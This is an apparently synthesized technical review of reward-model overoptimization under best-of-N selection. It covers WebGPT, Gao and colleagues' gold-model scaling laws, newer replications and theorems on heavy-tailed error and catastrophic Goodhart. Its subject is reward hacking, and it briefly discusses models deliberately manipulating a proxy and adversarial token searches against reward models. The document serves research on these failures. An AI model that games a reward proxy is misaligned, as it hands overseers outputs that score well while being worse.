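Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" that show how a reward model can err. Most assumed a Western wedding, often an American one. Eight pointed out that there is no standard wedding, but two of these made the point only about American weddings. The reward model scored one of those two highest of all 64.

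Best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning, at 68% against 58%, although both used the same reward model. This doesn't show that selection is the better way to optimize a given score, because best-of-64 had 64 browsing sessions and the reinforcement-learning model got one attempt. Best-of-64 could therefore visit many more websites and choose among the results with hindsight. Nakano and colleagues also suggest that the reward model may have been harder for best-of-N to exploit, because its training data came mainly from the reference model and from best-of-N. They add that reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, has settings that need tuning. Applying best-of-N to the reinforcement-learning model gave little improvement over best-of-N alone.

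### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

An appendix to *WebGPT* gives a method for estimating average quality at every N from a single pool of answers. This is better than the obvious method of drawing N answers, judging the winner, and repeating, which uses 64 draws for each judged winner at N = 64. A researcher using the obvious method who also wants results for N = 16 has to start again.

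A program draws a pool of M answers to one prompt, where M is at least the largest N of interest, and ranks them by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to M (highest). Any N answers picked at random from the pool form a fair batch of N draws. The method averages the true quality of the top-ranked answer in each batch over all possible batches of size N.

Nobody has to list the batches. The answer with rank i wins a batch if the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers ranked below it. Its share of the wins, and therefore its weight in the average, is

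C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The estimate is the sum of each answer's weight times its true quality. It is unbiased, because each batch on its own gives an unbiased estimate and averaging preserves that.

Take a pool of four answers whose true qualities, from the lowest proxy score to the highest, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The score has ranked the first three correctly and put a mediocre answer on top. For N = 2 there are six possible pairs. The top answer wins all three pairs it belongs to, the answer below it wins two, the next wins one, and the lowest wins none. The expected quality is

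(1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.58

The same count for each N gives the whole curve:

| N | Possible batches | Wins for 0.2 | Wins for 0.5 | Wins for 0.9 | Wins for 0.4 | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Quality rises at first because selection gets rid of the worst answer, and then falls as the overrated one wins more often.

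The top answer always has weight N/M, so the right-hand end of the curve depends on very few judgments. If the judge in this example had given the top answer 0.9 instead of 0.4, the four estimates would have been 0.63, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.90, and the decline would have disappeared. Estimates for neighbouring values of N also share most of their data, so one misjudged answer distorts a whole stretch of the curve, which can look smooth and still be wrong. The remedy is to use pools much larger than N and average over many prompts.

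With N = 64, the direct method splits a pool of 256 answers into four batches and yields four winners. The weighted average is roughly as precise as averaging seven independent winners, and the same pool can be used to estimate the result for every smaller N. For N = 64, the 16 highest-ranked answers carry about 99% of the weight, so judges could skip nearly all the rest.

Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to score the pool in place of people. Its predictions closely matched human preferences up to N = 64, but they expected the predictions to become too optimistic at some larger N.

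### Cost and noise

People judge only the selected answers, so testing a large N takes no more human work than testing a small one, but generating the answers takes more computation. Stiennon and colleagues could use an N of 2,048 because a small model wrote each summary in a few dozen tokens. A WebGPT answer could take up to 100 browsing actions by a model more than a hundred times larger, and that study stopped at an N of 64.

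Labeling time limits how finely researchers can trace the curve. Labelers needed about ten minutes for each WebGPT comparison because they checked each claim against its references. At that pace, separating a preference rate of 68% at one N from 66% at another by two standard errors would take about 4,400 comparisons per rate, or nearly 1,500 hours of work for both. Asking several people about each comparison reduces the noise but multiplies the labeling time. In the summarization study, a majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeler.

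Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds the same difficulty across large collections of human preferences for chat, images and code. Most comparisons between models have small margins, which would take far more judgments to detect than researchers usually collect. Where the signal is spread evenly over the prompts, allocating the judgments more cleverly doesn't help much. Choosing the set of prompts carefully does help, because it reduces the variation between prompts. Lee concludes that an inconclusive or negative result often means that too few judgments were collected, and shouldn't be read as proof that two models are equally good.

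This matters for best-of-N because quality changes least from one N to the next near its peak. Human judges can detect large effects, such as the gain from one draw to 64 or the advantage of a reward model over ROUGE. They are much worse at finding the N where quality stops improving, and a curve that seems to level off may still be slowly rising or falling.

Human preferences can also differ from what a developer wants. WebGPT's labelers judged whether the references supported an answer's claims and did no independent research. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even when those references don't fairly represent the evidence. Stronger selection could then raise the preference rate while making the answers less accurate.

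Both experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that varies N and has people rate the selected answers, though one may exist. *From Curiosity to Caution* varies N, but it measures accuracy on school-level maths problems, where a program can check the answers.

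## Experiments with a reward model in place of human judges

Human judges are too slow and too inconsistent to trace a whole curve of quality against N, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced them with a large reward model. Scoring an answer with a model takes little compute, and the same answer always gets the same score, so they could measure quality at values of N in the tens of thousands.

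### The design

The gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow written instructions. Its score counts as true quality by definition. The proxies are smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The reference model has 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in a few. All these models use the GPT-3 architecture.

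The researchers built a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, each between two answers that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. They set aside 10% for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. The answer with the higher score from the gold model was always marked as preferred, so the labels have no noise. Human labelers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time in the studies described in the previous section.

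The researchers then ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the outputs it selected. They used WebGPT's subset estimator to estimate the results for every N from one pool of outputs. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the reference model's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### The shape of the curve

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score first rises with N and later falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. After trying various formulas, Gao and colleagues settled on

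R = d(α − βd)

where R is the average gold score of the selected answers and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β differ from proxy to proxy, and the researchers found them by fitting the formula to the measured scores.

The square root is a natural choice because, when scores follow a bell curve, the largest possible gain in proxy score is proportional to d (see the second section). With a perfect proxy, R would then be close to a straight line in d. The coefficient α is the slope of the curve at d = 0, and β determines how quickly the curve bends away from that line.

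Multiplying out gives R = αd − βd², whose slope is α − 2βd. The slope is zero, and the gold score is highest, at

d = α / (2β)

Putting this value back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β). The score returns to its starting level of zero where α − βd = 0, which is at

d = α / β

This distance is twice the distance at the peak, so the KL divergence is four times its value there. Beyond this distance, the selected answers are worse on average than a single unselected draw.

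With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an N of about 1,400.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 196 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

This curve is very flat near its peak. Best-of-64 gets 92% of the maximum gain with less than 5% of the draws needed to reach the peak, and going on to 60,000 draws loses only 7% of the maximum. It would take 196 billion draws per prompt for the gain to fall to zero.

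The flatness also makes the best N hard to locate. If β were 10% higher in this example, the peak would be at about 475 draws, and if it were 10% lower, at about 6,100. Either change would alter the height of the peak by only about a tenth.

### The prediction for N = 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The good fit over that range proves little, because someone who can try several formulas with adjustable coefficients will probably find one that fits. They then collected new data up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and compared them with a curve fitted only to the earlier data. This was a true prediction because the new scores had no influence on the choice of formula and could have contradicted it. The researchers report that the prediction was accurate.

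The test was needed because this formula predicts a fall whenever β is positive, even if quality is only levelling off. Suppose a proxy is perfect and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Quality then equals the score and never falls as N grows. The gain over a single draw is 0.30 at N = 4 and 0.48 at N = 64, and it approaches 0.50. A curve of the form d(α − βd) through the points at N = 4 and N = 64 peaks at about 310 draws, so it wrongly forecasts overoptimization. At N = 60,000 it predicts a gain of 0.40, while the true gain is 0.50.

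The test extends the range of d less than the number of draws suggests. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 draws raises d by 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula also can't hold indefinitely. It implies that quality falls without limit as d grows, but the probability of the top-scoring answer limits the KL divergence on any one prompt. Extrapolating a rising curve is no safer. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) advise against doing it beyond the number of answers in the pool.

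The proxy score was harder to predict than the gold score. It looks roughly linear in d but bends slightly, and a linear fit did not work well. Fits to the early part of the curve underestimated the proxy score at larger d.

### Proxy size, training data and the reference model

With the reference model and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, α and β change smoothly as the proxy grows, roughly in line with the logarithm of its number of parameters. Larger proxies have a smaller β and reach higher gold scores. The trend is regular enough to predict the peak score for a proxy of a given size. Proxy size can also change the best N enormously. If β halved from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example above and α stayed at 1, the peak gold score would double to 2.5, but the peak would move from 6.25 to 25 nats. No practical N would reach it, so quality would keep rising as N increased throughout the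 practical range.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not follow such a clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Guessing gives a validation loss, the prediction error on held-out comparisons, of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, and training on them four times gave 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so the proxies were limited by the amount of data, not the number of training steps. Larger proxies needed nearly as much data as small ones to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to the setup.

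They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to selection, whether that loss came from a large model or a large dataset. A comparison of validation loss with the gold score at N = 1,000 weakly supported this.

To test the effect of the reference model's size, the researchers used a 12-million-parameter proxy to select answers from the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a more capable model might be expected to produce more answers that exploit the proxy's errors and so peak earlier. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that the position of the peak depends on the proxy alone.

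### What the two coefficients may represent

To interpret α and β, Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The regressional kind comes from noise. Suppose that the proxy score is quality plus independent noise and that both follow bell curves. If an answer's proxy score is some number of points above average, its expected quality is above average by that number times

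variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the noise and true quality have equal variances, a one-point increase in the proxy score corresponds to an average increase of half a point in quality. Noise of this kind slows the rise in quality but can never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues link it to α. The proxy score rises with d at a slope steeper than α, and they interpret the difference as the part of selection that favors outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores.

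They link β mainly to the extremal kind, in which selection reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn to favour length, and selection then finds answers so long that more length no longer helps. On this reading, larger proxies have a smaller β because they cope better with unfamiliar answers.

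Causal Goodharting occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but picking long answers doesn't make them informative. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like noise in their data. In adversarial Goodharting, the model that writes the answers deliberately manipulates the proxy, which would require more capable models than theirs.

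The experiments don't test this reading of β, and a later derivation shows that β can be positive for other reasons. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study the exponentially tilted distribution from the second section when its strength, here written t, is small. To a first approximation, average quality rises by t times the covariance of quality and score, and the KL divergence is t²/2 times the variance of the score. Eliminating t gives a gain proportional to √KL. Keeping the next term as well gives

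gain ≈ A√KL + B × KL

which has the same shape as the best-of-N formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The first coefficient is

A = √2 × (correlation of score and quality) × (standard deviation of quality)

If the same expression applied to best-of-N, the invented α = 1 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.71.

The second coefficient, B, depends on the shapes of the two distributions. It is zero if score and quality jointly follow a bell curve, consistent with the result that bell-curve noise never causes a fall. It can be negative if answers with extreme scores in either direction tend to be low quality. It can also be negative because the proxy score has a long upper tail, since a tilt of a given strength then requires more nats. This can happen even if the proxy scores unfamiliar answers accurately.

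Choi and colleagues used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, estimating A and B from some items and predicting the gain on others. The two-term formula predicted better than the √KL term alone, so human judgments give its shape some support. But they checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 can reach 0.19. They warn that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off, not that it will eventually fall.

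### What the gold model can miss

The gold model is itself a reward model trained on human comparisons, and it makes mistakes too. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* prints the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked from the samples of the 1.2-billion-parameter reference model.

| N | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
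|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge, which best-of-10 selects but best-of-30 does not. The gold model correctly scores the best-of-30 answer below the sponge, but it also scores the pothole above the sponge. A person who knows the riddle would probably rate the output at N = 10 highest, whereas the gold score is highest at N = 30,000. Scores for a single prompt rise and fall unevenly like this as N increases, and the curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

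Errors that the proxy shares with the gold model are more serious than errors of the gold model alone. If both overrate confident nonsense, selection will favour it and the experiment will record an improvement. The two are especially likely to share errors here because they have the same architecture and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. The 2023 conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that the method can therefore give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the bound is likely to get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This weakens the finding about proxy size, because some of the apparent robustness of the 3-billion-parameter proxy may come from its resemblance to the 6-billion-parameter gold model.

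The gold model learned from labelers' choices, so the measurements also don't capture any gap between those choices and what people want. All the main results come from one set of prompts, although the researchers mention seeing similar-looking curves with WebGPT.

Gao and colleagues did not expect deliberate manipulation from models this weak. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can work out what a proxy rewards and write answers to exploit it.

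### Newer open models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that refits the formula d(α − βd) to best-of-N results from newer open models, though one may exist. Several studies repeat the basic design and test other parts of the account.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) replaces human judges with a gold model, a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3. The proxy reward models are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model comes from a different family than the proxies and is at least 17 times larger, so they should share fewer errors. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, enough to study best-of-N up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

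They ask how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of training comparisons, which is the relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. In a simplified model, where the qualities of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve, they prove that the gain can't exceed

σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with K is the limit for bell-curve scores derived earlier. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further selection can't raise the limit. The useful K therefore grows with log M. Since K grows with log N, the useful number of draws grows roughly in proportion to M. A real reward model generalizes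 from compared answers to others, which the formula represents only crudely, through p.

The experiments fit the prediction well. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score of the smallest proxies followed a straight line in √(log M), which accounted for 99.2% of the variation. Lines in log M, √M and M accounted for 99.0%, 80% and 57%, respectively. The test could not distinguish log M from √(log M) for these proxies, but for the two larger sizes √(log M) fit clearly better when the labels had no noise. When Aouad and colleagues added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, the same trend held with slightly more scatter, so the pattern probably did not come from the original design's noise-free labels. The number of prompts in these runs grew with M, from 2 to 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts.

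Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used small open models from three families, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and values of N up to 256, or about 4.5 nats. They averaged the scores of two gold models and calculated the share of the gain in proxy score that had no matching gain in gold score, measuring both in standard deviations. At N = 64, this share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Since every figure is below 100%, the selected answers were still better on average than unselected ones.

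Wang and colleagues also checked whether a proxy is easier to exploit when it comes from the same family as the reference model. Proxies overrated answers from their own family by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations at N = 1, but this bias barely changed as N grew to 256, so it did not make selection more misleading. To check the gold models, they compared the gold models' choices with those of language models from other families, which agreed on 85% to 87% of pairs. Because these judges are also models, the comparison would miss any errors they share with the gold models.

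*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests best-of-N up to N = 405, or 5 nats, with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model based on Mistral. The paper compares three kinds of proxy, each trained on the same 40,000 comparisons. Proxy scores rose steadily with N for all three. Answers selected by the standard kind, trained as described in the first section, had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores.

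## Why true quality can fall as N grows

Experiments with gold reward models have found that true quality can fall as N grows, but a curve fitted to the results does not explain why. An explanation has to start with which answers best-of-N returns and how good they are.

### Quality by rank

Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u of the proxy score by N × u^(N−1). Write Q(u) for the average true quality of the reference model's answers at that percentile. The average true quality of the selected answers is then

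V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues, who credit this identity to a 2025 paper by Khalaf and colleagues, build their theory in *Whether or Where?* on it. It requires independent draws and scores without ties. It holds for a single prompt, and also for an average over prompts if Q is averaged in the same way.

The formula uses only the ranking of the scores. As Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant ranks answers perfectly, however large the constant is. The size of the gap between proxy score and true quality therefore does not show whether selection does harm.

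N determines which part of the curve matters. At N = 64, half of all winners come from the top 1.1% of answers, and in general best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N or so. Gui and colleagues put a limit on what can stay hidden above that. If two quality-by-rank curves differ only in the top share δ of answers, the resulting values of V(N) differ by at most

(range of true quality) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

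which is roughly the range times Nδ when Nδ is small.

In an invented example, true quality rises steadily with proxy rank from 0 to 0.99 across the bottom 99% of answers, but is 0.2 for every answer in the top 1%. The proxy ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly.

| N | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.61 |
| 256 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 |

Quality peaks at N = 11, and from N = 98 the selected answers are worse than a single draw. If only the top 0.1% were bad, the peak would move to N = 35 and the selected answers would stay better than a single draw until about N = 980. In both cases the peak comes well before N = 1/δ, because the gain from further draws becomes small while bad answers are still rarely selected.

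### When the curve can turn

One more draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The gain from going from N to N + 1 draws is

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in quality at percentile u. The weight u^N (1 − u) is the probability that the current winner ranks below u and the new draw ranks above it, so that the new draw carries the result past that point. The weight is never negative, and it is largest at u = N/(N + 1). If Q never falls, every additional draw therefore helps or makes no difference.

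Gui and colleagues extend this to curves that fall somewhere. They prove that V(N) has no more turning points than the quality-by-rank curve Q(u), so best-of-N can smooth out a rise or fall in Q but can't create one. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls from there to the highest rank, V also has a single peak, at a finite N. It is then safe to stop at the first N where another draw brings no gain, because no later draw will bring one either.

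This result doesn't depend on how the proxy makes its errors. It would fail mainly if draws influenced one another, as when a system revises earlier answers. The single-peak rule can also fail when quality is averaged over prompts. If easy prompts peak at a small N and hard prompts at a large one, the averaged curve may have several turns even though each prompt's curve has only one.

The question is then what makes Q turn down near the top.

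### Bell-curve error: a shortfall without a decline

As the previous section explained, independent bell-curve error slows the rise in true quality but never reverses it. For example, suppose N = 64 and true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score then has a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41). The winner scores 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.3 points.

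On average, half of that lead is error and half is true quality, a gain of 1.66 standard deviations. Selecting with a perfect proxy would have gained 2.34 standard deviations from 64 draws and needed only about 13 draws to gain 1.66.

Whatever the variances of quality and error, the gain in true quality is the gain from a perfect proxy multiplied by the correlation between proxy score and quality, which is 0.71 here. If the error had nine times the variance of quality, the correlation would be 0.32 and best-of-64 would still gain 0.74 standard deviations, so large errors alone do not produce overoptimization.

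### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

The bell curve matters in this argument because its extreme values are very rare. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. A proxy score of 4 can come from a good answer with an error of 3 or a bad answer with an error of 4. The rarer an error of 4 is compared with an error of 3, the more likely it is that the answer is good.

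The table compares three standard distributions of error. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that shrink by a constant factor with each unit of error. The Student-t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, has tails that shrink only as a power of the error, so very large errors are far more common.

| Proxy score | Share of good answers, bell-curve error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
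|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 73% | 55% |

With bell-curve error, an error of 4 is about 33 times rarer than an error of 3, and the ratio keeps growing as scores rise, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer. With Laplace error, the ratio is always e, or about 2.72, so beyond a score of 1, a higher score adds no evidence. With Student-t error, an error of 20 is almost as common as an error of 19. A score of 20 means the error was extreme and gives little information about the answer.

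Gui and colleagues turn this comparison into a theorem. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls at very large errors, in nats per unit of error. As N grows, the average true quality of the selected answers approaches

average of (quality × e^(λ × quality)) / average of e^(λ × quality)

with both averages taken over the reference model's answers. This is the exponential tilt from the second section, with true quality in place of the proxy score and λ as its strength.

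- For bell-curve error λ is infinite, and quality approaches its maximum.
- For Laplace error λ is 1 divided by the scale of the error, and quality levels off between the average and the maximum. It levels off at 73% good answers in the example above, and would do so at 62% if the error were twice as wide.
- For heavy-tailed error λ is zero, and quality returns to the average of unselected answers. If any finite N does better than that, the best N is finite.

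The theorem assumes that true quality is bounded and that the error is independent of it. The error's density must be positive and reasonably smooth, and λ must approach a limit. If the error is normally distributed, quality can reach its maximum only if the reference model also produces answers arbitrarily close to that maximum.

A related result covers all N, not just the limit. If the logarithm of the error's density never curves upward, as with the bell curve and the Laplace distribution, then Q never falls, whatever the distribution of true quality. For any other smooth error distribution, some mixture of two quality levels makes Q fall somewhere. So with independent error, a decline requires a density whose tail flattens out on a logarithmic scale.

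Even when true quality approaches its maximum as N grows, it can do so slowly. If the error follows a bell curve and true quality is spread evenly up to its maximum, the gap to that maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N) for large N. Going from a thousand draws to a million closes only 29% of the gap that remains at a thousand.

In the half-good example, when the error follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the share of selected answers that are good peaks at about 72% at N = 11. It falls to 66% at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 54% at N = 10,000. Gui and colleagues find that the position of this peak depends mainly on how heavy the tail is. With one degree of freedom the best N is 5, and with five it is between 22 and 24. Tripling the width of the error lowers these peaks but hardly changes the N at which they occur. With thirty degrees of freedom, the distribution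 is so close to a bell curve that the return to the average would not be visible at any practical N, although the theorem guarantees it.

Rare errors can have the same effect. Suppose a reward model has bell-curve error on all but one answer in 10,000, and heavy-tailed error on the exception. Up to N = 100, these exceptions can change average quality by at most about 1% of its range. But they supply nearly all the most extreme scores, so for large enough N quality returns to the average. Gui and colleagues conclude that no measured curve can rule out a later decline. For any curve measured up to some N, another quality-by-rank curve matches it arbitrarily closely over that range and then returns to the average.

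### Heavy tails when quality has no ceiling

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, drop the assumption that true quality is bounded. Their theorem concerns the simple filter that draws answers until one reaches a fixed proxy score t. Write V for true quality and X for the error. The theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, meaning that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, almost always one of them is very large by itself. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. Pareto and log-normal distributions satisfy this.
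- Extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero.

As the threshold t rises, the average quality of the accepted answers then approaches the average quality of all answers, so the gain in true quality disappears even though the proxy score grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

When quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the error follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, answers with a proxy score of 10 are on average about 0.4 better than ordinary answers, and those with a score of 100 are only about 0.04 better. An enormous error can produce a score of 100 on its own, and it is about as likely to do so for a poor answer as for a good one.

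The result for the filter also holds for best-of-N. If the second-highest of N scores is t, the winner is a random answer with a score above t. Best-of-N is therefore a filter whose threshold is the second-highest score, which rises without limit as N grows.

A reply under the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that the theorem doesn't predict arbitrarily bad outcomes because they can't occur under its assumptions. An error that is independent of quality can make the ranking uninformative, but it isn't systematically higher for terrible answers.

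Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse for light tails. Let X be the error. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, the error is independent of quality, and quality has a finite average but no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. Bell-curve error meets the condition on the ratio, but Laplace error does not because its ratio stays constant.

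Heavy tails also make the KL divergence a less reliable guide to what optimization has done. Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer's proxy score exceeds x is about 1/x³ for large x. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand lifts the average proxy score by about one point or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in a million gives about the same lift with less than 0.0001 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, some distribution of answers has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Best-of-N can't combine the two, because it never makes an answer more than N times as probable, but a method that changes the model's weights could in principle. When quality has light tails, a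 tiny KL divergence also means almost no change in average quality, so almost all of the gain in proxy score is error.

### Whether reward models have heavy tails

To see whether this applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open ones. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly like a bell curve, as did that of the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The shape of the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

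Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama's probability of producing it was about e^−1340. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original and gain only about 0.02 points of average score. These scores are therefore far from heavy-tailed, although the search covered a tiny fraction of all sequences.

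Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The tails of the score distribution are also less informative about best-of-N than they seem, because best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Taking logarithms of positive scores can turn a heavy-tailed distribution into a light-tailed one without changing which answers are selected. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the proxy score is quality plus independent error, which puts the score in the same units as quality. Without that assumption, the shape of the score distribution alone isn't enough to determine whether selection helps.

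Kwa and colleagues use their measurements to interpret the declines that Gao and colleagues found in the previous section's experiments. Those declines should not have happened if reward-model error were light-tailed and independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on quality. They acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

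### Error that depends on quality

True quality can fall as N grows if the proxy's error depends on true quality, even when the proxy is right on average for answers of every quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For answers within one standard deviation of the average, the proxy's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy scores all other answers exactly.

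Excellent answers then have to reach a high score on merit, while ordinary ones can reach it by luck. About one draw in 190 is an ordinary answer that scores above 5, but only one in 3.5 million is an excellent answer that does. Average true quality is still about 0.9 above the mean at a proxy score of 2, but only 0.3 above it at a score of 4. Kwa and colleagues give its limit at extreme scores as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the noisy band, because the error within that band is an independent bell curve, so selecting for high scores favours the band's best answers. Either way, average true quality stays bounded, although the reference model can produce answers of unlimited quality.

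If the errors are widest on bad answers, selection can do worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues study errors that follow a bell curve at each quality level r, with a standard deviation σ(r) that depends on r. The logarithm of the probability that an answer of quality r gets a very high score s is roughly

−s² / (2σ(r)²) + s × r / σ(r)²

The first term grows as s² and depends on r only through the width of the error. The second term, which depends on r directly, grows only as s, so the first term dominates at extreme scores. The selected answers then come from whichever quality level has the widest error. If that level is below average, best-of-N with a large enough N returns worse answers than a single unselected draw.

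True quality can fall as N grows when the proxy multiplies quality by a random factor. Suppose true quality runs from −2 to 1 and the score equals quality times (1 + noise), where the noise is normally distributed with mean zero. The spread of the errors is proportional to quality's distance from zero, so it is widest at −2, and best-of-N converges on the worst answers as N grows. This happens even though quality, noise and score all have light tails and each answer's expected score equals its true quality.

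The result assumes that quality is bounded, that the error's width changes continuously with quality, and that the error is widest at a single quality level. If two levels tie for the widest error, the s² term is the same for both, so the outcome depends on the smaller terms. If the error at some other quality level had heavier tails than a bell curve, those tails would determine the outcome regardless of the widths. Gui and colleagues explain an extreme score first by the heaviest tail, then by the widest error, and only then by the highest quality.

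### Right and wrong answers

Many problems in mathematics and programming have answers that are simply correct or incorrect. The quality-by-rank curve then gives the share of correct answers at each rank. At a given proxy score, the odds that an answer is correct are

(odds for an unselected answer) × (density of that score among correct answers / density among incorrect answers)

This is Bayes' rule and needs no assumption about how errors arise. As N grows, the best-of-N success rate approaches 100% if the density ratio grows without limit at high scores, zero if the ratio approaches zero, and the unselected rate if the ratio approaches 1.

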